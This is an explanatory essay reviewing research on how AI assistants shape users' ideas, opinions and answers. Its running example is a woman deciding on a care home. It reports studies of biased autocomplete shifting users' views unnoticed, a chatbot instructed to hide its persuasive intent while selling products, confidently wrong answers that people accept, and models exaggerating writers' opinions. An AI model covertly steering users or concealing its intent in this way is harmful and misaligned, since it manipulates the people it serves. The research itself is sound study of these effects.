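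Perfect and Stark then tested whether personal relevance could explain the effect. A student who improves the idea of using a brick as a doorstop might picture it in her own hallway, and later think the idea was hers because it suits her home so well. The researchers asked students to improve some ideas for their own use and others for someone aged 65 or over. A week later, the students tried to recall their own ideas. Each could wrongly claim up to twelve ideas of each kind from the rest of her group. In the first experiment, 27 students wrongly claimed an average of 0.26 ideas that nobody had revisited and about 1.36 improved ideas. In the second, with 29 students and more realistic topics such as student life, the averages were 0.62 and 1.59. In both experiments, improving an idea for an older person had the same effect as improving it for oneself.

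These studies used small groups of undergraduates, who claimed few of other people's ideas in absolute terms. The finding is persuasive because it has held up against so many alternative explanations. Stark (2005), in *The Effects of Idea Elaboration on Unconscious Plagiarism*, concludes that people claim another person's idea because they have done creative work on it, rather than because it is familiar. A possible explanation, from the source monitoring framework, is that thinking of improvements leaves the same traces of effort as thinking of an idea, so a week later people can't easily tell the two apart.

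Ana did much the same with the care home. She compared its cost with that of carers, thought about how it would suit her mother and considered her own tiredness. Every evening she added more of her own reasoning to the idea, which made it harder to recognize as a suggestion. This is uncomfortable because a good adviser would recommend careful thought. A user who accepts a suggestion without thinking it over may be more likely to remember that it was a suggestion.

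People also make the opposite mistake and credit others with their own ideas. Hollins and colleagues had pairs of people take turns producing ideas, and later asked them to recall either their own or their partner's. People listed their own ideas as their partner's more often than the reverse. Earlier research had missed this because hardly any studies had asked participants to recall a partner's ideas. Hollins and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people more often credited their partner with their own ideas if they hadn't worked on the ideas since, but more often claimed their partner's ideas if they had improved them. Working on an idea therefore seems to bias people toward claiming it, in addition to blurring their memory of where it came from.

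### Remembering which ideas came from a chatbot

Zindulka and colleagues ran the most direct test of these effects with a language model. They recruited 184 adults in the United States and Britain, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week. Each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, and entered five ideas for each in one to three keywords. Participants used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini for half of the problems and worked alone on the rest. They then added a sentence to each of the forty ideas, again using the chatbot for half of them.

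This 2×2 design gave four combinations. In one, a participant might get the idea "resilient infrastructure" from the chatbot and write her own sentence about how tough buildings and roads withstand storms.

About six days later, participants saw their forty sentences mixed with twenty new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea "on my own" or "with AI support", and then answered the same question about the sentence itself. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would be about remembering their earlier work, so few had probably kept notes.

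The table gives the estimated chance that participants were right about where an idea came from. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how often they said the idea was their own.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea's source | Said the idea was their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 62.3% |
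| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 20.7% |

Participants did worst when the chatbot supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence themselves. They were right 37.7 percent of the time, less than the 50 percent they would have got by tossing a coin. Zindulka and colleagues also express the drop from 92.4 percent as a 95 percent fall in the odds of a right answer, from about twelve right answers for every wrong one to about 0.6.

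Zindulka and colleagues conclude that people remember sources better when they use AI for both steps or for neither. The last column suggests an explanation that doesn't require better memory. When participants wrote the sentence themselves, they were 30 percentage points more likely to call the idea their own if they had also thought of it. When they thought of the idea themselves, they were 28 points more likely to call it their own if they had also written the sentence. So who wrote the sentence affected their judgments about the idea's source almost as much as who had the idea. Participants saw only the sentence during the test, and they may have recognized it as theirs and assumed that the idea was too. That assumption is correct whenever both came from the same source, so people would do well in those cases even if they remembered nothing about the idea itself.

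The framework predicts that people reason this way, and many participants described doing something like it. When asked about their strategies, 58 percent mentioned clues in the writing such as tone, grammar, length or British spelling. Participants were better at identifying who wrote the sentences, probably in part because they could see the words. Their accuracy was between 79 and 92 percent across the four combinations.

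Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. They rated it at about 85 out of 100 when both the idea and the sentence were their own, and at about 80 when the sentence was their own but the idea was the chatbot's. When the idea was the chatbot's, those who were right were no more confident than those who were wrong. Ana's brother can therefore learn very little from her certainty that the care home was her idea.

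### Separating memory from guessing

A person can answer correctly by remembering or by guessing. Psychologists separate the two with a *multinomial model*, in which they treat each answer as the result of a few hidden steps and use the pattern of answers to estimate how likely each step is.

In the version that Zindulka and colleagues used, a person first recognizes an item with probability $d$. If she recognizes it, she remembers its source with probability $s$. If she doesn't remember the source, she guesses "with AI support" with probability $\beta$ and "on my own" otherwise. A fourth number, the chance of claiming to recognize something new, comes from the unseen sentences. For an idea that came from the AI, the chance that a person recognizes it and calls it her own is

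$$d\,(1-s)\,(1-\beta)$$

because she must recognize the idea, fail to remember its source, and then guess wrong.

For ideas, Zindulka and colleagues estimated the probabilities that people recognize an idea ($d = 0.86$), remember the source of one they recognize ($s = 0.39$), and guess "AI" when they don't remember the source ($\beta = 0.43$). Out of a hundred ideas from the chatbot, people would recognize 86 and remember the source of about 34. They would have to guess for the remaining 52 or 53 they recognize, choosing "AI" for about 23 and "on my own" for about 30. In total they would credit the AI with 56 or 57 of its hundred ideas, but about two in five of those correct answers would be guesses.

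The same calculation can be done for ideas that people had themselves. Out of a hundred, they remember the source of about 34, correctly guess that about 30 were their own, and wrongly attribute about 23 to the AI. People therefore make both mistakes, but they lean moderately toward claiming ideas as their own. For sentences, they remembered the source more often ($s = 0.62$), and their guesses leaned toward crediting the AI ($\beta = 0.60$). Zindulka and colleagues suggest that an idea without wording feels like a thought, and so like one's own, whereas a polished sentence reminds people of a chatbot.

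These estimates are averages over all four combinations, so they can't reproduce the 37.7 percent in the table. They imply that people credit the AI with about 65 percent of its ideas that they recognize. The observed figure for people who wrote their own sentences was far lower, so either their memory was worse than average or they guessed much more often that an idea was their own. We can't tell which from the model. It also failed to capture how answers about particular items were related, and Zindulka and colleagues advise treating its numbers as summaries of average behavior.

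### How far the experiment applies to Ana

Participants in the AI conditions had to paste text from the chatbot and could edit it only by deleting parts. Outside the laboratory, people rephrase what they read, combine it with other material or act on it without writing anything down. Ana, for example, never copied the words "residential care home" into a box. Pasting gives a person less to remember than typing, so the experiment may exaggerate how often people forget. But the paste-only rule also prevented participants from reworking the chatbot's ideas at that stage, and reworking increased false claims in Stark's experiments. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

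The question "on my own or with AI support?" also doesn't allow for ideas that came from both. Suppose a participant thought of taxing plastic bags, typed this into the chatbot and pasted its reply, "plastic levies". The experimenters would count the idea as AI-supported, so if she answered "on my own", they would record an error, though her answer would be defensible. Some of the apparent forgetting may be disagreement about what counts as having an idea.

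The topics were also chosen to avoid strong feelings. Participants produced forty ideas in one sitting on subjects like phishing emails, in which they had no stake, while Ana had one idea and a great deal at stake. People check sources more carefully when mistakes have serious consequences, so she might do better than the participants did. But the mistake that seems serious to her is choosing the wrong home, not misremembering who first mentioned it. She has also had several weeks to forget, and has probably worked harder on her idea than any participant did on theirs.

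Ana could also look it up. The experimenters deliberately kept participants from seeing their earlier chats, but she can probably scroll back to March. She would only look, though, if she suspected there was something to find.

In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) looked at an earlier stage, when people first read something. They asked 101 German speakers to imagine preparing for a pub quiz and showed them 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites. Three sites, including ChatGPT, carried text by an AI, and three, including Wikipedia, carried text by people. In a surprise test, participants had to say which site each statement came from. If they had noticed whether a source was human or AI, their wrong answers should have been sites of the same kind, such as Gemini instead of ChatGPT. Using another multinomial model, the researchers estimated the chance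 of remembering that a statement came from an AI site at 0.00, and from a human site at 0.12.

Participants hardly remembered the individual sites either, with estimates of 0.01 and 0.05. They recognized most of the statements but seem to have ignored their sources. The experiment therefore shows that people may not note that a statement came from an AI unless they have a reason to, but it doesn't show that they are especially bad at remembering AI as a source. Someone who never stored the source can't recall it later by trying harder.

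### Mistaking available knowledge for one's own

Research on internet search has found a more general version of the mistake. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) asked some people to look up explanations online, then had everyone rate how well they could explain unrelated topics. Those who had searched rated themselves higher. Ward (2021) found that people who used Google to answer general-knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory and expected to do better on a later test without the internet.

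Ward's participants were predicting how they would do without Google, so their optimism was misplaced even if Google counted as part of their minds while they used it. They misjudged how much they knew in general, whereas Ana is wrong about where one idea came from. A user could easily make both errors, or only the second. She might correctly remember that the assistant explained care-home contracts to her and still overestimate how well she could explain one to her brother.

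People who have an assistant write a whole piece for them may remember less of it, which leaves them less to misremember as their own. In a small essay-writing study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), mentioned by Zindulka and colleagues, people who used a language model recalled less of their own essays than people who used a search engine or worked unaided, and recordings of their brain activity showed weaker engagement. They also reported less ownership of the essays, perhaps partly because they had done less of the work. Poor memory for a text therefore doesn't automatically make it seem like one's own.

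### Knowing the source and signing anyway

People can also put their names to text they know an AI wrote. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked thirty people to produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and upload them to a website. Participants wrote one card themselves. The others came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and participants either edited a card, chose one of three, or took the only one on offer. When asked whether each text should belong to them or to the AI, they said on average that the cards the AI had written should belong to the AI.

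Yet most of them entered only their own names in the box marked "author". For each of the three AI methods, only six or seven of the thirty mentioned the AI. Draxler and colleagues call this gap between what people feel and what they declare the *AI Ghostwriter Effect*. Forgetting can't explain it, because participants filled in the box during the session in which they made the cards.

Their reasons were often sensible. One called the AI "just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". Another expected friends to be offended that she hadn't bothered to write. Seventeen of the thirty thought people shouldn't have to label texts that AI had helped produce.

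A second study, with 96 people, suggests that the empty author box was one reason people in the first study often left out the AI. This time participants picked authors from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and 71 of them credited the AI. Each participant also received a card supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, and 79 credited a human writer, although an AI had written all of the cards. The two studies differed in other ways, so the list may not account for the whole change, but some people in the first study had probably never considered that a program could be named as an author.

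Even with the list, whom people thought a text belonged to was only loosely related to whom they named as its author. The correlation between thinking that a text belonged to the AI and naming the AI as an author was 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was about the same for Sasha. Postcards are a trivial case and GPT-3 is long out of date, but human ghostwriting, including that of political speeches, has long worked this way.

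Remembering where something came from, feeling that it is one's own and claiming to be its author are therefore separate. Ana knows that the assistant drafted her email to the care home, and the phrasing may not even sound like her, but she signs it because that is how people send emails. She doesn't remember where the idea of the care home came from, feels that it is hers and would say so if her brother asked. He would hear her claim both, and he couldn't tell that she is following a convention with the email but is mistaken about the idea.

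Ana would probably also take responsibility for both. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), people imagined sharing a bank's lending decisions with a teammate and then learning that the team had discriminated against applicants. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their own responsibility at about 48 if the teammate was an AI and about 41 if it was human. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to people believing that AI is less autonomous than a person. The cases were imagined and the gap in this first study was small, though it appeared again in three more. If Ana told her brother that the decision was entirely hers, she might mean only that a program can't be held responsible for it.

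## How assistants change opinions and answers without being noticed

Ana took weeks to forget where the care-home idea came from, but an assistant can also influence her while she is using it. Suppose she is writing to her brother about their mother. She types "I've been thinking that Mum" and pauses, and the assistant suggests an ending. She can accept it, change it or keep typing, but she has read that ending before settling on her own. The next morning she may remember clearly that the assistant made suggestions and still not know whether they changed her mind.

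### Autocomplete with a built-in bias

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) tested this kind of influence in two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) had already found that an assistant configured to praise or criticize social media moved its users' opinions modestly in the same direction.

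*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the newer experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. One group wrote unaided. Another had an autocomplete tool, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that the researchers had programmed to favor testing. It suggested phrases of about 24 words, which people could accept by pressing tab. A third group wrote without the tool but first read a list of the AI's arguments. Afterward, everyone filled in a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to make the study's purpose harder to guess.

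On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the biased tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. The average would shift that much if about half the group moved one step, for example from "not sure" to the next answer up, and the rest didn't move.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the tool ran on GPT-4, and it leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view," and the tool continued that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment. The researchers had asked for everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person moved. People who used the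 tool moved toward its position, while the control group didn't move, so neither the passage of time nor writing an essay can explain the shift.

Most users didn't notice. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the tool had influenced their thinking or their arguments. The first figure is hard to interpret because the question combined reasonableness with balance. The Eighth Amendment argument is reasonable, and someone who thought so might agree without having considered whether the suggestions were balanced. The denials are better evidence that users didn't notice, since the comparison with the control group shows that many of them must have been wrong.

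The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent of tool users who accepted none of the suggested text. They chose whether to accept suggestions, so they may differ from the control group in other ways. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with their assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that happened here too, the people who accepted nothing probably started further than average from the tool's position, which makes their shift toward it more striking.

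### Why warnings didn't help

The researchers expected a warning to reduce the shift, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also gives a reason from persuasion research, which is that people who know in advance that someone will try to persuade them may come up with counterarguments and resist.

In the second experiment, the team warned some participants about the tool's bias before they wrote and others afterward. Neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. This is less surprising if the warnings were easy to ignore. Science News likens one of them to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which users see so often that they may no longer read it. Naaman, however, describes telling people outright that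 the AI would be biased. The team may also have missed a small benefit because it divided the participants among several conditions. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the research, told Dolan that the warnings didn't "reliably" reduce the influence.

A warning may fail because it doesn't tell the writer what to do. If Ana knew that her software favored care homes, she would still have to work out which of her thoughts it had prompted and what she would have thought without it. Each suggestion might look sensible on its own, because the bias lies partly in the suggestions that never appear. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if people saw them alongside the suggestions.

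Telling people afterward has a different problem. They have already considered the arguments, and a good argument is still good even if biased software supplied it. Some participants may have kept their new opinions for that reason. That would be sensible if they had also looked for opposing arguments, but the tool didn't help them find any. Disclosure may therefore protect informed consent less than people tend to assume.

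In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot tried to persuade people to choose particular products. Only 22.3 percent of participants reported any bias, and only 14.6 percent did so when the researchers had instructed the model to hide its intentions. Making the persuasion explicit roughly doubled people's average score for detecting the bias, from 17.9 to 35.1 percent, which is still low. As with the autocomplete tool, participants largely stood by their choices after learning about the influence, though some may simply have liked the product.

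### How writing can change the writer's mind

Williams-Ceci and colleagues included the group that read a list of arguments to test whether the suggestions changed people's opinions simply by giving them arguments they hadn't thought of. The list had a weaker effect than autocomplete, so new information may account for part of the shift but can't account for all of it. They conclude that the tool works partly by leading people to put biased viewpoints into their own writing. But their comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of writing, because people can skim a list, whereas autocomplete shows them one argument at a time, where they are already looking, and fits it to their sentence.

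The conclusion agrees with older research on *self-persuasion*, people's tendency to be influenced more by arguments they produce or develop themselves than by someone else's. Williams-Ceci told Dolan about three ways this might work. Suppose Ana accepts a suggestion and sends her brother a message saying that their mother isn't safe at home. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, she would be uncomfortable having written one thing while believing another, so she would bring her opinion into line with the message. According to self-perception theory, she would infer her opinion from her behavior, much as her brother would, and conclude that she must believe the message because she wrote it. The third possibility is *biased scanning*, in which writing the message makes her think of the dangers of her mother living at home, and they are still on her mind when someone asks her opinion.

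The experiments weren't designed to tell these explanations apart, but it matters which is right. If biased scanning is the cause, the shift might fade as people remember the advantages of staying at home. In the version of dissonance Williams-Ceci describes, people consciously adjust the opinion they report, so their private opinion may hardly have changed. This version fits poorly with the finding that most people denied being influenced.

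All three explanations assume that the suggestions changed what people wrote, but it is unclear how they could have done so for people who accepted none. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a possible answer in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, and replayed each session to ask what the writer had been thinking at particular moments. They also analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

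Writers said that the suggestions interrupted them. They would stop to think, a suggestion would appear within a second or two, and they would read it instead of finishing their thought. Bhat and colleagues describe a change from asking "What do I think about this?" to asking "Do I agree with this suggestion?" The new question takes less effort, and some writers accepted a suggestion as long as it didn't contradict them. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Writers then added examples from their own lives. (In Stark's experiments, people who developed an idea in a similar way were more likely to remember it as their own.)

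Suggestions can influence what a person writes about even if the person accepts none of them. One participant, who disliked how positive the assistant was about social media, used the essay to argue against its points.

The session data are consistent with this. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as bullying, had about four times the odds of writing about it and 1.65 times the odds of including it in text they typed themselves. Part of this may be because autocomplete continues what the writer has started, so someone already writing about bullying will see more suggestions about it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids that problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people with no assistant, while people with the positive one wrote more about friends, family and global connections.

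On average the assistant supplied about 31 percent of the text, yet people finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, apparently because reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved. They felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything, but they had no say in which suggestions appeared.

Writing with an assistant can change opinions, but it doesn't always. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built a tool that helps people write stories about their own lives under different policies. In an experiment with 1,007 people, some wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. Their support for science funding was 0.10 standard deviations higher than that of people who used the tool to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity, and the difference could have been due to chance.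 In a second experiment, with 894 people, writing about a cyberattack on satellites increased support for satellite security by 0.67 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing, and by 0.54 compared with reading a fixed story about such an attack.

These participants could see what their stories were about, so the influence was less hidden than in the autocomplete experiments. The two experiments also measured attitudes with different questions, which may explain some of the difference in results. Familiarity with the subject seems to matter too. Even on science funding, the tool had some effect on people who said they knew little about it and almost none on the others. Ana had never thought about care homes before March, so she may have been easier to influence than someone who had already visited a few.

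### Accepting wrong answers

Opinions on the death penalty can't be checked against an answer key, so the autocomplete experiments can't show whether people's opinions got better or worse. Shaw and Nave used puzzles with right answers in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Their data cover 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts, mostly from three preregistered experiments.

Each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short, confident explanation.

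The table shows the percentage of puzzles that people solved in the first and third experiments. For nearly half of the puzzles in the last two columns, people had the assistant available but didn't consult it.

| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, ordinary conditions | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, with payment and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

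In the first experiment, people with the assistant scored about 25 percentage points higher on the puzzles than people without it when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern the signature of *cognitive surrender*, which they define as adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition or deliberation. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person delegates part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as when using a calculator.

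In the first experiment, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong followed its answer 79.8 percent of the time. Across all the studies, they followed the wrong answer 73.2 percent of the time, rejected it and found the right one 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1 percent of the time. Accounts of the research give different rates, perhaps because some cite the first experiment and others cite all the studies combined.

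Neither rate measures surrender directly, because the researchers couldn't observe how much anyone thought. Some participants may have considered the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Others may have already reached the same wrong answer, since the assistant made the mistakes people tend to make on these puzzles, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent therefore indicates the harm better than the rate at which people followed wrong answers.

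Shaw and Nave don't consider surrender inherently irrational. Deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best policy, and their own data illustrate this. Although the assistant was wrong about half the time, people who had it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles on average, compared with 45.8 percent for people who didn't. But their confidence rose from 65.3 to 77.0 percent, more than their accuracy did. Confidence also wasn't significantly lower among people who happened to face more puzzles on which the assistant was wrong.

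Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds for each puzzle. These people did worse overall, but the same pattern remained. Among those who consulted the assistant at least twice, accuracy was 71.3 percent when it was right and 12.1 percent when it was wrong.

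In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had solved the puzzle. They rejected 42.3 percent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. But payment and feedback also helped people when they had no assistant. With payment and feedback, people did about 19 points worse with a wrong assistant than alone, compared with about 12 points worse without them. Each person solved only one puzzle alone, so these gaps are rough. Still, they suggest that payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles and more willing to reject wrong advice, but didn't make a wrong assistant any less harmful. The researchers always combined payment with feedback, so we can't tell which helped more.

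Sometimes the best response to a hard question is to admit that one doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports how often people did this, which Shaw and Nave didn't measure. In its five experiments, 3,132 people were asked about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions and a language model that almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, but those who could consult the model did so only 6 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the figures were 44 and 3 percent.

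In another of the experiments, access to the model raised people's confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100 and reduced their share of right answers from 28 to 10 percent. When the researchers paid for right answers and charged for wrong ones, people consulted the model less often and got more answers right. Reminding them of the stakes before every question also made them decline to answer more often, but they still did so only 8 percent of the time with the model, compared with 41 percent without it. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared unprompted, as autocomplete does.

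These results support Shaw and Nave's account with different questions and a different model, though they are not an exact replication. Marcoccia and colleagues used advice that was nearly always bad because, as they point out, it is hard to criticize people for deferring to advice that is usually good. But their participants had no easy way to know the advice was bad. Someone who has often had good answers from an assistant could reasonably expect it to know about a famous film.

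### Ordinary assistants and lasting effects

The autocomplete experiments show what a provider could do with a deliberately biased tool, but they don't show that ordinary commercial assistants change opinions in the same way. Ana's case also differs from the experiments because the care-home idea came in a chat reply that she noticed and disliked, not in a phrase that appeared while she was typing.

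In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek without instructing the models to favor a side. In their main study, 1,501 people in Britain wrote paragraphs about political proposals. For each proposal, a model then wrote another paragraph based on the writer's rating, notes or own text, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers changed only 23 percent of these paragraphs, mostly slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63 percent of cases. In about half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

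Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. The models exaggerated less when they had a complete paragraph to improve or rewrite, but readers still got a different impression of the writer.

Most writers said they did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme. In a follow-up, some participants saw a warning that it tends to do this, but they edited no more than the others and preferred the AI version about as often. Warnings about autocomplete also failed, but the reason may be different here, because these writers may have noticed the exaggeration and accepted it in return for clearer prose. When the researchers selected drafts that stayed closer to the writer's position, the exaggeration fell by more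 than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI version dropped from 58.9 to 48.8 percent. A provider that trains its models on users' approval would therefore have some incentive to leave the exaggeration in.

Röttger and colleagues measured how readers saw the writers, but did not test whether the writers' own opinions changed. If self-persuasion works as its theories suggest, a writer who approves a stronger version of her opinion might come to believe the stronger version. An assistant with no political agenda could then move people's opinions, though this remains a conjecture.

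Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so the half-point shift may have disappeared within days, or grown if people kept using the tool. Shaw and Nave observed each person for only one session. Someone who uses an assistant for months has more chances to catch its mistakes, but also more time to get into the habit of not checking.

These experiments also don't show that people are especially bad at noticing influence from AI. Williams-Ceci and colleagues compared autocomplete with a list of arguments, not with a biased human co-writer, and neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues included a human adviser. People might defer just as readily to a confident friend. Bhat and colleagues compare their assistant to the press, which can influence what people think about by choosing what to cover, even when it doesn't change their conclusions. Newspaper readers may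 not notice that influence either. But anyone can buy the same newspaper and see what it left out, while Ana's brother can't see the suggestions that appeared as she wrote her message to him.

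## Whether a request still shows what the user wants

Ana's request for an email to the care home is evidence that she wants her mother to move there. That evidence is weaker if people often make such requests without wanting what they ask for, and a suggestion from the assistant can make this much more common. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much.

Suppose that 30 percent of an assistant's users want some service, X. Of those who want it, 90 percent ask for it. So do 5 percent of the rest, perhaps because they are curious or are asking for a friend. Let $W$ stand for wanting X and $R$ for requesting it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives

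$$P(W \mid R) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.305} \approx 0.885$$

so a request implies an 88.5 percent chance that the user wants X.

Now suppose that the assistant first suggests X to everybody, and half of the people who would not have asked adopt the suggestion. The share who ask rises from 90 to 95 percent among users who want X, and from 5 to 52.5 percent among the rest. The chance that someone who asks wants X falls to about 44 percent:

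$$P(W \mid R) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.3}{0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.525 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.285}{0.6525} \approx 0.437$$

Out of 2,000 users, 600 want X and 1,400 don't. Without the suggestion, 540 of the first group and 70 of the second ask for X. The suggestion adds 30 requests from people who already wanted X and 665 from people who didn't. Requests more than double, but most now come from people who didn't want X beforehand, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the suggestion is a success.

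### What the drop depends on

The chance falls so far because people in the example are equally suggestible whether or not they want X. Real people are probably choosier. If the suggestion persuades half of the people who want X but wouldn't have asked, and only 5 percent of the others, the chance falls only to 81 percent. Ana seemed choosy in early March, when she read about care homes and moved on. She made her request after another month of conversations with the same assistant.

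The chance that someone who asks for X wants it also depends on how many people adopt the suggestion and who sees it. If only a tenth of those who wouldn't have asked adopt it, the chance is 73 percent. If all of them do, everyone asks for X, so a request is no evidence of wanting it and the chance is the original 30 percent. A well-designed assistant would also avoid suggesting X to everybody. If it chose a group in which half the people want X, and half of those who wouldn't have asked adopted the suggestion, the chance would be 64 percent.

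We can also measure how strongly a request indicates that the user wants X, regardless of how popular X is. Without the suggestion, people who want X are 18 times as likely to request it as people who don't. The suggestion reduces that ratio to 1.8. An assistant with a record of its suggestion could allow for this. Without the record, it would be about 88 percent confident that the user wants X when it should be about 44 percent confident.

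All of this assumes that the suggestion changes what people ask for without changing what they want. But someone who had never heard of X may read the suggestion, realize that X is just what she needs, and ask for it. The 44 percent is the chance that a user who asks for X wanted it *before* the suggestion. If half of the 665 people in the example came to want X after reading about it, the chance that someone who asks now wants it is 69 percent. If all of them did, it is 95 percent, which is higher than it would have been without any suggestion. The number of requests is the same in every case, so the provider can't use it to tell which is true.

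People often discover what they want as they go along. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes many human goals as partly latent, meaning that people haven't expressed them or don't yet know they have them. It cites a 2008 study in which people asked to list their objectives often left out some that they later recognized as important. Perhaps Ana had long wanted to stop lying awake worrying about another fall, and the assistant showed her a way to do it. But she would send the same email if she had instead grown used to an idea that she would have rejected after a good night's sleep.

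Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether users always have an existing preference to discover. They review decades of research suggesting that people partly construct their preferences while making choices and answering questions. For example, people like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Making a choice can also change a person's preferences, most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain. If people do form preferences this way, the 30 percent in the example may depend on how someone asks the question. This matters a great deal for a decision as unfamiliar as Ana's, but hardly at all for a train ticket, which people either want or don't.

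Whether people follow through on a request might help show whether they want it. Molinaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-generated goals, even when the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated. The explanation was that people felt more ownership of their own goals. But Ana believes the care home was her own idea, so she may pursue it just as firmly as if it were.

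### Who introduced each requirement

The Bayesian example treats a request as a single thing that someone either wants or doesn't, but real requests usually have several parts. Ana's email might ask for a ground-floor room, a trial stay and a weekday visit, and only one of these might have been her idea. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a method for working out who contributed what.

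They describe a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements, each specific enough to check with a yes or no. If the outcome is an itinerary for a day in Manhattan, one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. *Goal shaping* means adding or changing these requirements.

CoTrace uses language models to analyze a conversation in four steps. It divides each message into small actions, such as asking, suggesting or drafting, and classifies each one as shaping the goal, carrying it out or neither. It lists the requirements and records when someone created, revised or dropped each of them. It then looks for earlier actions that influenced each requirement, either directly, by stating or changing it, or indirectly, by providing something that prompted it. Finally, it adds up the scores. If $I(a \to r)$ is the influence of action $a$ on requirement $r$, on a scale from 0 to 5, a speaker's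 contribution to shaping that requirement is

$$\sum_{a \in S} I(a \to r)$$

where $S$ is the set of goal-shaping actions by that speaker. The same sum over the speaker's other actions, those that carried out the work, gives a separate score. A requirement that Ana typed herself can therefore still count partly as the assistant's.

Kim and colleagues used CoTrace to analyze 638 logs of real conversations in which people used chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing or planning. Depending on the task, models did 11 to 26 percent of the work of shaping goals and almost all of the work of carrying them out. They rarely set the overall objective, but they created about 33 percent of the specific requirements in academic writing, 38 percent in planning and 47 percent in data analysis. Many of these requirements were details that users seldom specify, such as technical constraints and checks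 for errors.

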